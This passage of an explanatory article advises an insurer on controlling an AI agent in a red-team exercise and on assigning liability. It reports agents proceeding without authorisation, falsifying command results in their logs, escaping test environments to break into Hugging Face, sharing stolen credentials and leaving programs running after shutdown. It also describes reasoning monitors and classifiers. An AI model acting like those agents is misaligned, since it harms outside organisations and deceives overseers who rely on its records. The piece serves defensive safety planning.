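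The approval must also reach the system through a channel the operator can't write to. One OpenAI agent had paused because its next step would be unauthorised, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. METR describes a different agent that announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. In the insurer's system, a lack of reply should count as a refusal, and each approval should cover one exact command and expire after a few minutes.

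Independent logs are necessary because an operator's own record may be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had falsified a command's result in the record. All the examples were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. A red team would still be unwise to judge the defenders by such a record. The insurer's network and target machines should send logs to a computer the operator can't reach. Comparing these with the operator's transcript would also catch unintentional errors, such as the login that ARTEMIS wrongly reported as successful.

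A person or program has to watch the records during the run. OpenAI says its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved that system with knowledge of this incident, so it may do less well on the next one. Still, the agents that tampered with their recorded actions made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which makes reasoning a useful second source of evidence.

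The method for stopping an agent needs testing before the exercise. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. It reported that the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Programs that an agent has started may also keep running after the agent is stopped. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a program that checked for new instructions every five seconds.

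The insurer should have several independent ways to stop its operator, as the observers who supervised ARTEMIS did. In the rehearsal, the red team can let the operator start a harmless background job, then press stop and time how long all activity, including the job, takes to end.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is fast for people, but the agents needed only 26 minutes to share Hugging Face's credentials. It is safer for software to stop the run first and for people to decide whether to restart it. Anthropic has deployed a classifier that, when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms will interrupt some legitimate runs, but interrupting a run in an isolated copy does little harm.

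Finally, the operator needs an acceptable way to report failure. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. The insurer doesn't train the model, but it can word the goal so that a refusal by the registry counts as a complete answer, using "Find out whether the registry accepts the test file" instead of "Get the test file into the registry". The red team should also limit the time for each step and rehearse with a task it knows is impossible, such as reading a file that does not exist. If the operator starts searching other machines instead of reporting that the file is missing, it isn't ready for the exercise.

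These controls make an operator slower and less capable. Without internet access it can't look up a fault in an unfamiliar program, and waiting an hour for approval spoils the timing of an imitated attack. The insurer can accept this because its agent is searching for routes and repeating known tests. A company that wants an agent to behave exactly like an unrestricted criminal on live systems will have to accept less realism.

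### Who is responsible

An agent can't pay compensation or go to prison, so the responsibility has to fall on people and companies. Criminal hacking laws mostly concern intentional access, so a red team whose agent accidentally strays outside its limits may have committed no crime, depending on the country and what the team knew. A victim could still sue for negligence, and the dispute would be over whether the team had taken reasonable care. Since July 2026, it has been much harder to claim that an agent leaving its test environment was unforeseeable.

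Each party can reasonably be held responsible for what it controlled. The red team chooses the model, writes its instructions and gives it logins. The insurer approves the scope and provides the isolated copy. If the copy has a connection that the insurer said it lacked, the insurer deserves much of the blame, but a red team that never checked deserves some too. A model provider might share the blame if a safeguard it promised did not work, though it has a better defence if the red team deliberately removed the safeguards.

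Hugging Face had flaws in its dataset processing, and some of its users had exposed their logins, but a victim's weaknesses do not give anyone permission to exploit them. At most, these weaknesses might affect how a court divided the losses.

When responsibility is divided, each party may assume that another has made the checks, which is roughly what happened between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The insurer and its red team could approach safety checks the same way, with both testing the isolation, and let the contract specify how to divide the costs.

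People outside the exercise will also want an explanation and perhaps compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. An outside investigator is particularly useful here because the company whose agent caused the damage usually holds most of the evidence.

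The insurer's contract with its red team should name one person who is responsible for the operator whenever it is running and who can stop it without asking permission. It should also say who pays if the operator damages an outsider's system, who tells the outsider and how soon, and how long both parties must keep the logs. Notice has to be quick because the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins themselves, and the earliest incident dated from April.
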